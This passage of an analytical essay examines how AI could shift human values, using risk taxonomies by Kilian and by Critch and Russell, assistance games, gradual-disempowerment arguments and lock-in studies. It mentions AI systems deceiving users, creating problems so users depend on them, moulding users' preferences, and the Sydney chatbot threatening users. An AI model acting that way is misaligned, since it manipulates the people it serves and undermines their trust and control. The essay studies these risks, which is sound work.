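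Ashton cites a definition by England's Law Commission that may leave a loophole, because under it people do not obliquely intend a result if their purpose is to avoid it. A company might have its assistant remind users each Sunday to ring their parents, and say that it was trying to prevent the change its product was causing. A court would have to decide whether that was the company's real purpose.

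The scale also depends on people already agreeing about what counts as harm. A driver who foresees a crash knows that it would be bad, but the company's managers could foresee all ten million changes and sincerely believe that they were helping people escape their families' expectations. Rob Bensinger raised a related difficulty in the discussion of Krueger's post. He thought that if people began to talk about "recklessness risk", AI researchers might notice that they did not feel reckless at work and conclude that the problem was not theirs.

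Whether an actor is at fault is also separate from whether a risk is structural. The scale is about what an actor wanted or knew, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is about what that actor could have prevented. Both companies in the game may know exactly what the feature does to people, and so be at fault, even though neither could protect most users alone. *What we're missing*, a post on the EA Forum, defines structural risks as those where no individual actor or action can be specifically blamed. By that definition the risk in the game would not be structural, because we can blame both companies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is more useful for value change because it lets us hold companies responsible without assuming that one company's good behaviour would be enough.

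### Values in Kilian's classification

The most detailed attempt to subdivide structural risk is *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024), which sorts these risks into three groups by what comes first in the chain of causes.

Kilian uses the term antecedent structural causes for cases where existing social arrangements come first, such as pressure to release a model before testing it properly. Antecedent AI system causes are cases where the technology comes first, such as an AI system that makes it easier to design a biological weapon. In deleterious feedback loops, each side makes the other worse, as when companies' race to build AI leads governments to invest more, which speeds up the race. Kilian admits that deciding what came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem.

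None of the groups is about values, though changes in what people want appear as examples of other problems. Under AI system causes, Kilian describes the belief that social media algorithms gradually change people's preferences to make them more predictable, often by moving them towards extreme content. The main concern there is polarisation and the health of democracy. Under structural causes, Kilian expects organisations to hand more decisions to AI, which could narrow the range of choices people make. This could happen without any change in what people care about.

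Kilian also mentions feedback loops "twisting value structures", with an example from the First World War. All sides had considered unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable until Germany adopted it, and then they all took it up. This may be the closest the paper comes to describing value change, but the example is ambiguous. Governments may have come to think that sinking ships without warning was acceptable, or they may have still thought it was wrong but decided that holding back was too risky.

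The companion market could fit any of the three groups. The companies were competing for customers before the feature existed, so the cause could be structural. The feature changed what users wanted, so the cause could also be the AI system. Users who wanted more attachment then rewarded the companies for providing it, which is a feedback loop. The loop is probably the best description because it includes the other two, but the same label would fit companies competing to build faster chips, so it doesn't show that users' values changed.

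Kilian proposes an index of structural risk that measures how quickly AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces adopt it, what policies governments introduce and how much people depend on AI. The index does not measure "value erosion", which Kilian lists among several later risks that greater dependence makes more likely. If 100 million people relied on the advice assistant every day, the dependence score would be high whether or not 60% of them still put their families first.

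## Critch and Russell's six types, applied to value change

Kilian sorts structural risks by what came first in a chain of causes, whereas Critch and Russell (2023) sort harms by who is accountable for them. The title of their paper, *TASRA*, is short for "a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI". They call a harm societal-scale if it damages a whole society, for instance by bringing down its financial system, or if it affects enough individuals. The advice assistant changed the priorities of ten million people, so if that change was a harm, it was surely a societal-scale one.

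### The decision tree

To classify a harm that AI has caused, Critch and Russell ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology, stopping at the first "no", which determines the type.

| Question about the creators | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
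| Did they expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization |
| (Yes to all five) | 6. State weaponization |

The 2010 "flash crash" is a real example of diffusion of responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, and no single company caused it. A surprisingly addictive open-source program would be an example of the "bigger than expected" type. The "worse than expected" type would include a popular product that creates a problem and then partly solves it, but only for its own users. Willful indifference covers creators who knowingly let harm happen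 while pursuing something else, usually profit or influence. The two weaponization types require creators who want to hurt someone.

Critch and Russell sum up their scheme in three questions: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The question about unity is their main addition to an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who assumed that the creators of an AI system share an intention. When several systems built for different purposes cause harm together, their creators may not share one. Critch and Russell describe the diffusion of responsibility type as a hedge because it covers cases where questions about the creators' intentions have no good answer.

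### What the tree borrows from engineering

The tree is modelled on fault tree analysis, a method that safety engineers have used since the 1960s. As NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes it, engineers start with an event they want to avoid, such as the failure of a main engine, and work backwards to the causes that are necessary and sufficient to produce it, then to the causes of those causes. For example, if a lamp won't light, either the bulb has failed or no current is reaching it. If no current is reaching it, the fuse may have blown or the switch may be broken.

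Critch and Russell's version differs from an ordinary fault tree in two ways that matter for value change. First, every societal-scale harm from AI must belong to one of the six types, because each question has only two possible answers. Engineers don't usually promise such complete coverage. NASA warns in the handbook that a fault tree includes only the faults the analyst considers realistic, not every possible cause of failure.

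An ordinary fault tree covers one particular event, so engineers draw one tree for engine failure and another for a fuel leak. Critch and Russell's tree covers societal-scale harm of any kind, which is like drawing one tree for everything that could go wrong with an aircraft. They can do this because they ask about the people responsible, not about what broke. If they had started from a narrower event, such as "ten million people come to hold values they would reject on reflection", they would probably have needed to ask how the change happened.

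Critch and Russell admit that a taxonomy can cover everything without being useful. For example, sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would put every harm in exactly one of two groups, but nobody would learn anything from it. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful ways to intervene. Critch (2023) announced the paper in a forum post, also titled *TASRA*, and hoped the paper would persuade more people that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks.

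### Three stories about products that influence people

Critch and Russell illustrate most of the types with fictional stories. The two for diffusion of responsibility have little to do with values, because the people in them want much the same things throughout but lose the power to get them. In one, employers use a free algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested, and some of them turn to theft because they can't find work. In the other, automated companies come to trade mainly with each other and use up the farmland and drinking water that people need.

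Three other stories are better candidates for value change because they are about products that influence how people think, feel or live. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) is useful for reading them because it separates changes in behaviour from changes in preference. It treats a change in preference as a possible side effect of a change in behaviour.

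The Indulging Advice Bot is a chatbot that helps people talk about stress, and its effects are bigger than expected. In a six-month trial, users say it helps them a lot and almost never regret using it. The developers release a free version, and soon more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. Many consider leaving their jobs or courses. This would normally be a passing thought, but their friends have had the same advice and are considering it too. Whole groups of friends leave together, unemployment rises and public education suffers.

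This story is mainly about behaviour. The users may care about work as much as they ever did and leave because it is easier to do so with friends. Their idea of what is acceptable may also have changed, but the story doesn't depend on that. The harms Critch and Russell mention are unemployment and damage to education. If everyone had quickly found another job, the story would contain no harm, even if a generation had stopped caring about work.

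The trial missed the problem because the developers did not recruit whole groups of friends, so they never saw people reinforce each other's decisions. Most experiments on AI and opinions also measure people one at a time. If a new value spreads mainly because friends adopt it together, such experiments will underestimate how far AI can change values.

The Cynical Email Helper comes closer to value change. A company with more than a billion users releases a tool that drafts replies to emails and privately explains why each reply is a good idea. For example, it suggests that a user tell Julia he will be late for her party but not mention that he is seeing Kevin first, because she might be jealous. The tool learns from which drafts people send, and they send more when the explanations make them nervous. Over several years, many people become anxious, secretive and distrustful, and more easily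 offended as plain speaking grows rare. The company did not want this and had expected the tool to do good, so the result is worse than expected.

Anxiety is a mood, and distrust is mostly a belief about what other people are like. But becoming easier to offend could be a change in values, and the story fits two readings. If people have come to think that bluntness is wrong, they now rank tact above honesty. If they still admire bluntness and avoid it only because everyone else has become so easily offended, only their behaviour has changed.

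The developers in the story later wish they had asked users, "how are you feeling about your email today?" Asking this would have revealed the anxiety, but it might well have missed a change in values, because someone who has come to believe that decent people keep things from each other could feel happy about their email.

Critch and Russell's third story, Harmful A/B Testing, illustrates willful indifference. A firm called X-corp automatically tries out changes to its product and keeps those that attract more users. (A/B testing means giving different versions to different groups and comparing the results.) The system ends up causing people to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve, because this attracts users. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. One of them gets an outside organisation to investigate, but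 the investigators can't understand the testing system, so they find no fault and X-corp continues.

X-corp's users may not have changed their values. They behave differently and depend on the company more, but they might detest it, like the students who stayed on TikTok but would have paid for everyone to leave. A system that was easier to understand would have helped the investigators see what X-corp was rewarding. To find a change in values, they would also have needed to know what the users cared about before they signed up, which they could not have learned by understanding the software better.

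### Assistance games and the preferences they leave fixed

Critch and Russell discuss value change most directly when they consider remedies for technology that turns out worse than expected. They worry that a system learning from users' feedback, or from how much people use it, might learn to deceive users into thinking it is more helpful than it is. It might also learn racketeering, their term for creating new problems for users so that they rely on it more.

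As a partial solution, Critch and Russell suggest designing the system to solve an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, introduced these games. A person and a robot play together, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences, so the robot has to learn them from what the person does.

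In one of their examples, a woman and a robot make office supplies. A number θ between 0 and 1 describes how much she prefers paperclips to staples, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. She makes two items first, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so she likes paperclips slightly more. Ninety paperclips would be worth 0.52 × 90 = 46.8 to her, and fifty of each would be worth 50, so she wants the robot to make both. If she ignored the robot and made what she liked best, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make ninety. She does better to make one of each, worth 1, to show that she wants a mixture. She gives up 0.04 on her own work and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, acting as though the robot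 weren't there is not the best way to teach it.

The robot gains by learning what she wants because it does well only if she does. Critch and Russell point out that deceiving her would be a poor strategy, since it would distort the robot's own information about its goal. Creating problems for her would also lower the reward she and the robot share. Critch and Russell add that an assistance game can still go wrong if its designers make false assumptions, for instance about how people behave.

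However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as a "static" parameter, so nothing the robot does during the game can change it. If a real robot could convince the human that only paperclips matter, θ would rise to 1, and ninety paperclips would be worth 90 to her instead of 46.8. Carroll and colleagues studied this problem by letting a system influence the reward function. The original game leaves it out, so solving the game doesn't show whether the robot should persuade her.

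Critch and Russell concede that assistance games in their simplest form do not deal with the possibility that the technology will change the user's own preferences. They add that some users might endorse having an AI system change their core values, while others "might find the idea horrific". They also think it will be hard to limit AI's effects on the human mind, because people often use AI mainly to get information. They spend a few sentences on this before turning to systems that serve several people at once.

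Value change appears in the taxonomy as a weakness in a remedy for one of the six types, though it could happen under any of them. A state, a criminal, or many companies acting independently could also change people's preferences.

Russell (2022) discusses the problem more fully in *If We Succeed*, where he calls it the plasticity of human preferences. It is hard to explain how a rational person could choose to change their preferences, because their future self would then be less likely to do what they now want. Yet some change is essential, since nobody is born with the preferences of an adult. A machine that helps someone must also decide whether to serve the person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or an average over time. Russell warns that the machine may gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as propaganda makes people easier to rule.

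In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell distinguishes between the philosophical problem of how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change and the practical problem of ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to change them. If the values of the advice assistant's users drifted as a side effect of honest advice, and the assistant had no incentive to change them, solving the practical problem would not have prevented the drift.

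A better understanding of people could also give a robot more influence over them. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) studied robot arms that were supposed to complete a task with as little assistance as possible. The robot's objective did not include changing the person. But the researchers expected a robot that planned with a model of how people learn to begin influencing which tray someone wanted to use, or how they preferred to reach for a cup. A robot that did not account for people changing their minds made too little effort to influence them. Preferences about trays are very different from values, but the same reasoning would apply to an assistant that understood how its users came to care about their careers.

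Newer work on assistance games still leaves out this kind of influence. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, gives the first provably efficient learning methods for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. The person's preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can change them.

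Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also ask what happens if an opponent can choose the person's preferences after seeing the earlier rounds. In one simple version, the person has one of three preferences but only two signals to send, and the person and the assistant score a point whenever the assistant identifies the preference. Whatever learning method they use, the opponent can keep them an average of at least a sixth of a point per round behind the best fixed strategy, however long they play. This is a worst case, because an opponent who wants them to fail is much harder to deal with than a user whose tastes slowly follow the advice she gets. The result therefore does not rule out assistants that handle influence well, but it helps explain why the researchers assumed that the preferences were fixed in advance.

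### The advice assistant under six sets of facts

Critch and Russell's tree covers every possible harm, but it offers no way to tell whether an outcome is a harm. If, as before, six million of the ten million would regret the change on reflection, the change is a societal-scale harm, and its type depends on facts about the creators.

| Who made the assistant, and what they expected | Type | Remedies that Critch and Russell suggest |
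|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in many countries wrote it, and hundreds of firms run their own versions | Diffusion of responsibility | Regulation, and a body that monitors how systems interact |
| A small team released it as an experiment and expected a few thousand users | Bigger than expected | Limits on the system's impact, and more caution as use grows |
| A company expected 100 million users and thought the advice would only help them | Worse than expected | Systems that learn what benefits users, not just what they use |
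| A company expected the change to harm users and carried on because the product was profitable | Willful indifference | Audits, and systems that outsiders can understand |
| Fraudsters altered a copy to cut people off from relatives who might warn them | Criminal weaponization | Software that is hard to modify |
| A government used it to break up families in an enemy country | State weaponization | AI that helps states negotiate, and shared control of powerful systems |

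The users, their conversations and the fall from 60% to 50% could be exactly the same in all six cases.

The type of risk can also change while the assistant stays the same. Suppose a company expects its assistant to do good, and the share of users who put family first falls by two percentage points a year. After the first year, the company learns from a survey that many users will regret the change, and does nothing. The two million changes before the survey count as "worse than expected", and the next eight million count as "willful indifference". A user who changed her mind around the time of the survey could not tell which type applied to her.

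The classification also depends on how broadly we define "the technology". If we mean one company's assistant, it has a unified group of creators. If every rival assistant has the same effect, we could reasonably say that the technology is AI advice in general, and then nobody is primarily accountable. Critch and Russell take the broad view of the flash crash, treating many firms' algorithms together. Similarly, the fraudsters' case is criminal weaponization only if we count them as creators of the altered copy. If the creators are the people who built the original, who meant well and expected no great risk, the case falls under "worse than expected".

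The tree works least well when somebody changes values on purpose. Under the older division, the company that secretly instructed its assistant to promote ambition committed misuse. But Critch and Russell ask whether the creators intended *harm*. If the managers knew that customers would be worse off and didn't care, the type is "willful indifference", which also covers companies that never tried to influence anyone. If the managers sincerely believed that they were freeing people from demanding families, they expected no substantial risk, and the type is "worse than expected", which also covers a faulty email tool.

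A government with equally good intentions would be in that group too, because states are distinguished from other actors only when harm is intended. This problem hardly arises with a drone that carries explosives, since anyone who means to blow up a crowd means to harm it. But people who set out to change others' values very often believe they are doing them good.

### Who is responsible and what is lost

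Critch and Russell's questions are good for identifying who is accountable, and they separate several levels of knowledge and intent, much as the legal scale of fault does. But none of them is about what was damaged, so the same harm can belong to all six types, and each type contains harms that have little in common. Willful indifference, for example, also covers pollution, misinformation and the depletion of natural resources.

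A regulator who filed AI incidents by Critch and Russell's six types could have a case of value change in each of the six files and not notice that the cases had anything in common. American death certificates avoid a similar problem by recording both the cause of death, such as drowning, and the manner, such as accident, suicide or homicide. Critch and Russell's tree provides only something like the manner.

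Critch and Russell would probably reply that a taxonomy should record accountability because knowing who is responsible helps people decide how to intervene. They chose it for this reason, though they say that other taxonomies are possible and worth exploring. A small team that never expected 100 million users needs a warning and better testing. A company that knows what it is doing needs an audit and perhaps a lawsuit, and hundreds of firms with the same effect need a common rule. Officials who knew only that people had come to care less about their families would not know whom to approach.

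This defence is strong once somebody has found the harm but weaker before then, because the remedies often depend on knowing what to protect. Critch and Russell suggest, for instance, that developers could bar a system from influencing certain features of society. An assistant might then have to avoid advice that it predicts would raise unemployment. If its developers added people's values to the protected features, it might also have to avoid helping users outgrow a prejudice.

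Another suggestion is that a system should consider how many copies of it are running. If a chatbot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies do the same, the park becomes unbearable. That harm is easy to see because nobody gets the quiet lunch they wanted. If an assistant encourages a million people to move away for better jobs, it may weaken the expectation that children live near their parents. Some of those people will be sorry about this and others relieved, so it is much less clear when the assistant should become more cautious.

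The comparison with food safety has the same difficulty. Critch and Russell point out that small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health without anyone noticing it in a single meal. They want regulators to examine algorithms in a similar way, and companies with many users to keep accounts of how they affect people's well-being. This fits gradual value drift well, because each conversation with the advice assistant may also seem harmless. But regulators can measure lead, and people agree that it is harmful. To find value drift of any of the six types, regulators would need to know how people ranked their values before they used the assistant, and to judge whether the new ranking was worse. A company's accounts might show that its users were as happy as ever, even if ten million of them had stopped putting their families first.

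## Culture in the gradual disempowerment argument

Critch and Russell start by asking what the creators of a technology knew and wanted, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts by asking why the large systems a society depends on serve people at all. The paper argues that they do so partly because they can't run without people. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to look after people, and these reasons will weaken as AI takes over the work. Culture has needed people too, because only people could make it, understand it and decide what to pass on.

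Cultural disempowerment means that humans lose influence over how culture develops, as AI takes over making, spreading and selecting it. This can happen without value change, and value change can happen without it. Contraception changed people's values while humans were still producing all the culture. In principle, AI could write every song and novel without changing what anyone cares about, but Kulveit and colleagues think this is unlikely to last, because people get many of their values from the culture around them.

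### Why culture has depended on people

The argument treats culture as evolving. A cultural variant is an idea, practice, belief or value, such as a recipe, a prayer or the belief that grown children should live near their parents. Variants compete to be copied and kept. Frequently copied variants become common and the rest become rare, without anyone having to choose the overall result.

Until recently, every variant needed human hosts. A book could store an idea for centuries, but the idea had no effect until somebody read it and acted on it. This dependence loosely limited culture in two ways. Variants that helped their hosts tended to spread, since the hosts prospered, raised children and attracted imitators. Very harmful variants tended to die out with the communities that held them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, lasted a long time because they could recruit converts,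 but hardly any are left.

Many harmful practices survived despite these limits. Duelling and foot-binding lasted for centuries, because a practice can hurt many people and still leave enough of them alive to pass it on. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a sceptical response to the paper, accepts that the old limits existed and will lapse, but says only that they kept culture within bounds that left humans economically productive and therefore alive. The limits protected against collapse but did little to prevent value corruption, since people can be alive and productive while holding values they would reject on reflection.

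### What changes when AI takes part

AI can create, select and spread culture, whereas the printing press could only help people spread it. A model can write a story, a recommendation system can choose it from thousands of others, and a chatbot can repeat its moral to anyone who asks for advice. Cultural variants can then spread and persist even if they are useless or harmful to the people who encounter them.

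Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an early example of a persona passing from one AI system to others. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users and told a journalist that it loved him. Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot to try to get rid of this persona. But developers trained later models on text that included published articles and transcripts about Sydney, and some of those models could imitate it.

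Much of the spread still depended on people, who found the conversations startling and shared them. The episode shows that a pattern of behaviour can survive in AI systems after the original has gone. It is not a case of value change, since Sydney does not seem to have changed what anyone cares about.

How culture is selected matters more than how it is stored. When people decide what to pass on, they weigh many things at once, such as whether it is true, funny or good for their children. A company that uses AI to select content will probably rely on a measure that is easy to collect, such as viewing time. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which media companies use AI to make increasingly addictive content, which reshapes what people want and eventually becomes a tool for political persuasion.

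Speed makes this more dangerous. If AI can try a million versions of a story in the time a novelist takes to write one, it is more likely to find a version that exploits a human weakness. People also have less time to develop defences. Readers learned to distrust chain letters after seeing the same few for years.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans have a smaller share of influence over culture but may still live well, perhaps with better entertainment than anyone has today. In absolute disempowerment, people become worse off because culture stops meeting their needs or starts working against them. The advice assistant seems to be a case of relative disempowerment, since its users are as comfortable as before but ten million of them now rank family and career differently, largely because of the assistant.

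*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture a larger role than the economy or the state, because people govern both using values they get from culture. It describes a spiral in which a culture that no longer serves people leads to bad politics, which leads to bad regulation of the economy. Companies then adopt AI faster, which changes culture further. As evidence that this spiral has begun, the paper says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. This claim goes beyond the research, since reviews of studies on whether recommendation systems trap people in echo chambers have not reached a firm conclusion.

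### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the old limits could fail. Suppose that *a* is AI's share of all the copying of culture, from 0 to 1. For each host that a variant has this year, *h* is the number it would have next year if only people spread it, and *m* is the number if only AI did. Its actual growth is a weighted average:

growth = (1 − *a*)*h* + *a* × *m*

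A growth of 1 means the number of hosts stays the same. For example, a beneficial variant might have an *h* of 1.2 and an *m* of 1.0, and a harmful one an *h* of 0.8 and an *m* of 1.3. People tend to pass on the beneficial variant and drop the harmful one, while AI spreads the harmful one more than the beneficial one, perhaps because the harmful one holds people's attention.

| AI's share of copying | Growth of the beneficial variant | Growth of the harmful variant |
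|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 57% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.20 |

The two variants grow equally fast when 1.2 − 0.2*a* = 0.8 + 0.5*a*, so *a* is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 57%. Above that share, the harmful variant spreads faster. If each starts with 1,000 hosts and AI does none of the copying, after ten years the beneficial variant has about 6,200 hosts and the harmful one about 107. If AI does 80% of the copying, the beneficial variant has about 1,480 and the harmful one about 6,200.

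An earlier threshold, at 40%, is easier to miss. The harmful variant stops shrinking there, but the beneficial one still grows faster, so someone comparing the two would not notice that the limit that once removed harmful variants is gone.

The result depends heavily on *m*. If AI spread both variants equally well, with an *m* of 1.1 for each, the harmful variant would stop shrinking once AI's share reached 67%, but it would grow as fast as the beneficial one only at 100%. So more harmful variants survive if AI merely lacks people's reasons for rejecting them, but they outgrow beneficial variants only if AI favours them. Companies might cause this by selecting for attention, but they could also select for something better. Nobody has measured *m* for any value people actually hold.

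The model can also represent speed. A variant that grows by 20% in each round of copying has about nine times as many hosts after a year if each round takes a month. If each round takes a week, it has about 13,000 times as many, provided there are enough people. A society that needs a year to recognise a harmful idea could cope with the monthly version much more easily.

Even *a* would be hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing measures of human and AI influence over culture, but the two are often mixed. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with independent AI agents. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a post about ambition, changes two words and publishes it, and an algorithm shows it to her friends. She decided to publish it, so a person copied the idea, but AI systems chose the audience and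 nearly all the words.

### What people want and what culture makes them want

The labels "beneficial" and "harmful" were assumptions of the model. Kulveit and colleagues need to justify such labels, but their definition of alignment makes this difficult. In an early footnote, they define alignment by what humans want, so a culture is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. In a later footnote, in the discussion of culture, they acknowledge that culture also shapes what people want.

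Together, these two footnotes allow the odd result that AI can make culture better aligned with people even as people lose influence over it. Suppose AI-made stories gradually persuade people that human friends are a chore and that a companion chatbot is better company. Many people who now want friends and are lonely would come to want chatbots instead, and would have them. By the definition in the first footnote, culture would then be better aligned with people than it was before.

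The later footnote appeals to human welfare to avoid this problem, since a culture can be bad for people even if they have come to want it. This works well for the worst cases. If a popular ideology convinced people to stop eating or to refuse all medicine, they would suffer and die, and it would be clear that something had gone wrong whatever their preferences were. Most cases of absolute disempowerment are probably like this.

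The appeal to welfare works less well for the advice assistant, because philosophers disagree about what welfare is. If it is getting what one wants, then the change has to be judged by wants that culture has shaped. If it is feeling good, then the ten million users are no worse off as long as they are equally happy, and a lifetime of pleasant videos might be an improvement. A third view is that welfare consists of certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health, whether or not people want them. On this view the change could be bad, but someone has to decide which goods count, and people who put family first would choose different ones from people who put their careers first.

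An appeal to welfare can therefore show that a culture makes people ill or miserable, but not whether a comfortable population has the wrong values.

Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors, proposes in her own work judging a value change by whether people could have stopped or redirected it. This standard fits a paper about losing influence better than one based on wants. But it's hard to apply to a whole culture, because individuals have never had much control over one. Nobody voted to relax the rules about sex and marriage, for example, and a person who disliked the trend in 1970 could do little about it. Millions of people together influenced culture, mainly by being the ones who copied it. AI would remove this influence, which is real but much weaker than the control Ammann has in mind for individuals.

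### Evidence that people are becoming more alike

If AI systems select culture for large numbers of people, one early sign might be that people become more alike. Studies of writing and speech offer some evidence of this. Padmakumar and He (2023) found that people wrote essays that were more alike when they used a language model trained on human feedback. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) reported a similar effect on creative ideas. Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that words ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "delve", had become more common in recorded talks.

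The study of talks is interesting because no assistant was suggesting words to the speakers. But a person can pick up a word without adopting a value, and two people who write similar essays may still hold very different values.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs and values more directly. They define lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs has become dominant and persistent, while the alternatives have dwindled or vanished. They suspect a feedback loop could cause it. A user tells a chatbot what she thinks, and developers train the next model on conversations like hers. The new model repeats her view, mixed with everyone else's. She becomes more confident because she takes this as independent confirmation, though part of it is her own opinion. Developers then train another model on her more confident messages.

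In the mathematical version, one AI adviser and a group of people all try to estimate the same number. In every round, each person gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and hears the adviser's estimate, which draws on everyone's earlier beliefs. The outcome depends on how much the adviser and the people trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the adviser's. If the number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ is more than 1, the group never settles on the right answer, however many measurements its members make.

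With 100 people, the product is 0.81 when both weights are 0.09, and everyone eventually finds the truth, but when both weights are 0.11 it is 1.21, and nobody does. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, tiny weights would be enough for lock-in, though Qiu and colleagues note that trust usually falls as a group grows. If the adviser gave each person an equal share of a total weight of 1, the product would equal λ₂ for a group of any size. Lock-in would then require people to trust the adviser more than they trust themselves.

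The model is about facts and applies only partly to values. No measurement can establish the correct ranking of family and career, so a population can't converge on a false ranking in the sense that it can converge on a false belief about facts. The double counting might still carry over, which could make people more confident in their values, and their values more alike, without giving them any new reason to hold them.

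Qiu and colleagues then looked for such a loop in a year of real conversations, 837,989 in total, between 167,062 users and ChatGPT on a website that provided access to it. They used a language model to extract the concepts in users' messages, picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied those concepts were. Over the year, the concepts became less varied among people using GPT-4 and more varied among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model.

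The study also examined the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. If developers had trained the new version on recent conversations, the hypothesis predicts that variety would fall faster after the switch. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches that could be tested. In an analysis that followed only the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

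This is the most relevant part of the study because it involves real people. But it measured the variety of subjects they raised with a chatbot, and someone can ask about fewer moral questions without changing their mind on any of them. Something else that changed around the same dates might also explain the drops in variety. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't sure what caused the drops.

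### Simulated people

In an experiment in the same paper, a hundred agents each began with an opinion taken from an online debating forum, for instance on whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an authority that had read all their opinions, then updated their own. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

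The agents and the authority were all copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority. The experiment shows that a feedback loop can produce convergence in such a system, but it provides almost no information about whether or how quickly humans would converge.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* gives a strong reason for this caution. Language models played about 1,200 personas, based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, in about 4,000 conversations. More than half of the personas failed to express the values of the people they were based on, usually within the first two conversations. Only 2 to 7% changed substantially after that. If a simulated traditionalist doesn't express traditionalist values at the start, we can't learn much about real traditionalists from how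 she changes later.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) avoids this problem by not using language models. Its simulation consists of equations for 1,000 pairs, each made up of a user and a personal assistant, and 60 numbers represent each user's values. At each step, four influences change these numbers: chance, the neighbours' values, the user's living conditions, and the assistant. The assistant keeps a running average of the user's past values and pulls the user's current values back towards it.

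A woman who has always put her career first might begin to care more about her family when her father falls ill. If her AI assistant keeps planning her week around the career she used to want, it slows this change in her values, even though it isn't trying to influence them.

When conditions change at a steady rate, the assistant multiplies the gap between the user's values and the ones that would suit her conditions by 1 + α/λ, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her. Both are 0.1 in the researchers' standard settings, so the gap is twice what it would be without an assistant. If the pull is four times as strong, the gap is five times what it would be without an assistant. If the pull stays the same but the assistant updates four times as fast, the gap is only a quarter larger than it would be without one.

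The researchers also let people's values influence institutions, and found what they call double stagnation. Assistants slow changes in people's values, which slows changes in institutions, so conditions change less for everyone. For example, when institutions follow people's values as quickly as people adapt to their conditions, society changes half as fast as the outside forces acting on it if assistants have no pull, and a third as fast with the standard settings.

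Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will make culture change too fast, while this simulation suggests that it could make people's values change too slowly. Both could happen at once if AI filled public life with new ideas while personal assistants held each user to old habits. Tomašev and colleagues connect their work to gradual disempowerment differently, suggesting that people who trust an assistant because it agrees with them may not notice when they need to overrule it.

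In the simulation, two subcultures with opposite values, placed at +1 and −1, also merged, both moving towards 0 as social ties became stronger. This happened because people copied their neighbours. In stable conditions, the assistants had no effect on where the groups ended up. The assistants made the groups more alike only in an extension of the model where developers gave every assistant the same values.

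All these results depend on the assumption that some set of values suits current conditions best, and that people are worse off the further their own values are from it. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making an ethical claim, and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. If a society began to reward cruelty, the people slowest to change would count as maladapted in the model, but an assistant that reminded them of their old values would be helping them.

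### Criticisms and replies

The main criticism of the cultural argument is that people will still be the customers. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* grants that AI will probably make most of the culture people consume, but argues that humans will decide what sells as long as they have much more money than AI systems do. It also argues that people who fall for exploitative content will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others, including later generations, will copy those who choose better content and do well.

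In the illustrative model, customers would lower the harmful variant's *m*. If their choices brought *m* down from 1.3 to 1.1, the harmful variant would spread faster only when AI did more than 80% of the copying, and if *m* fell to 1.0, it would never spread faster.

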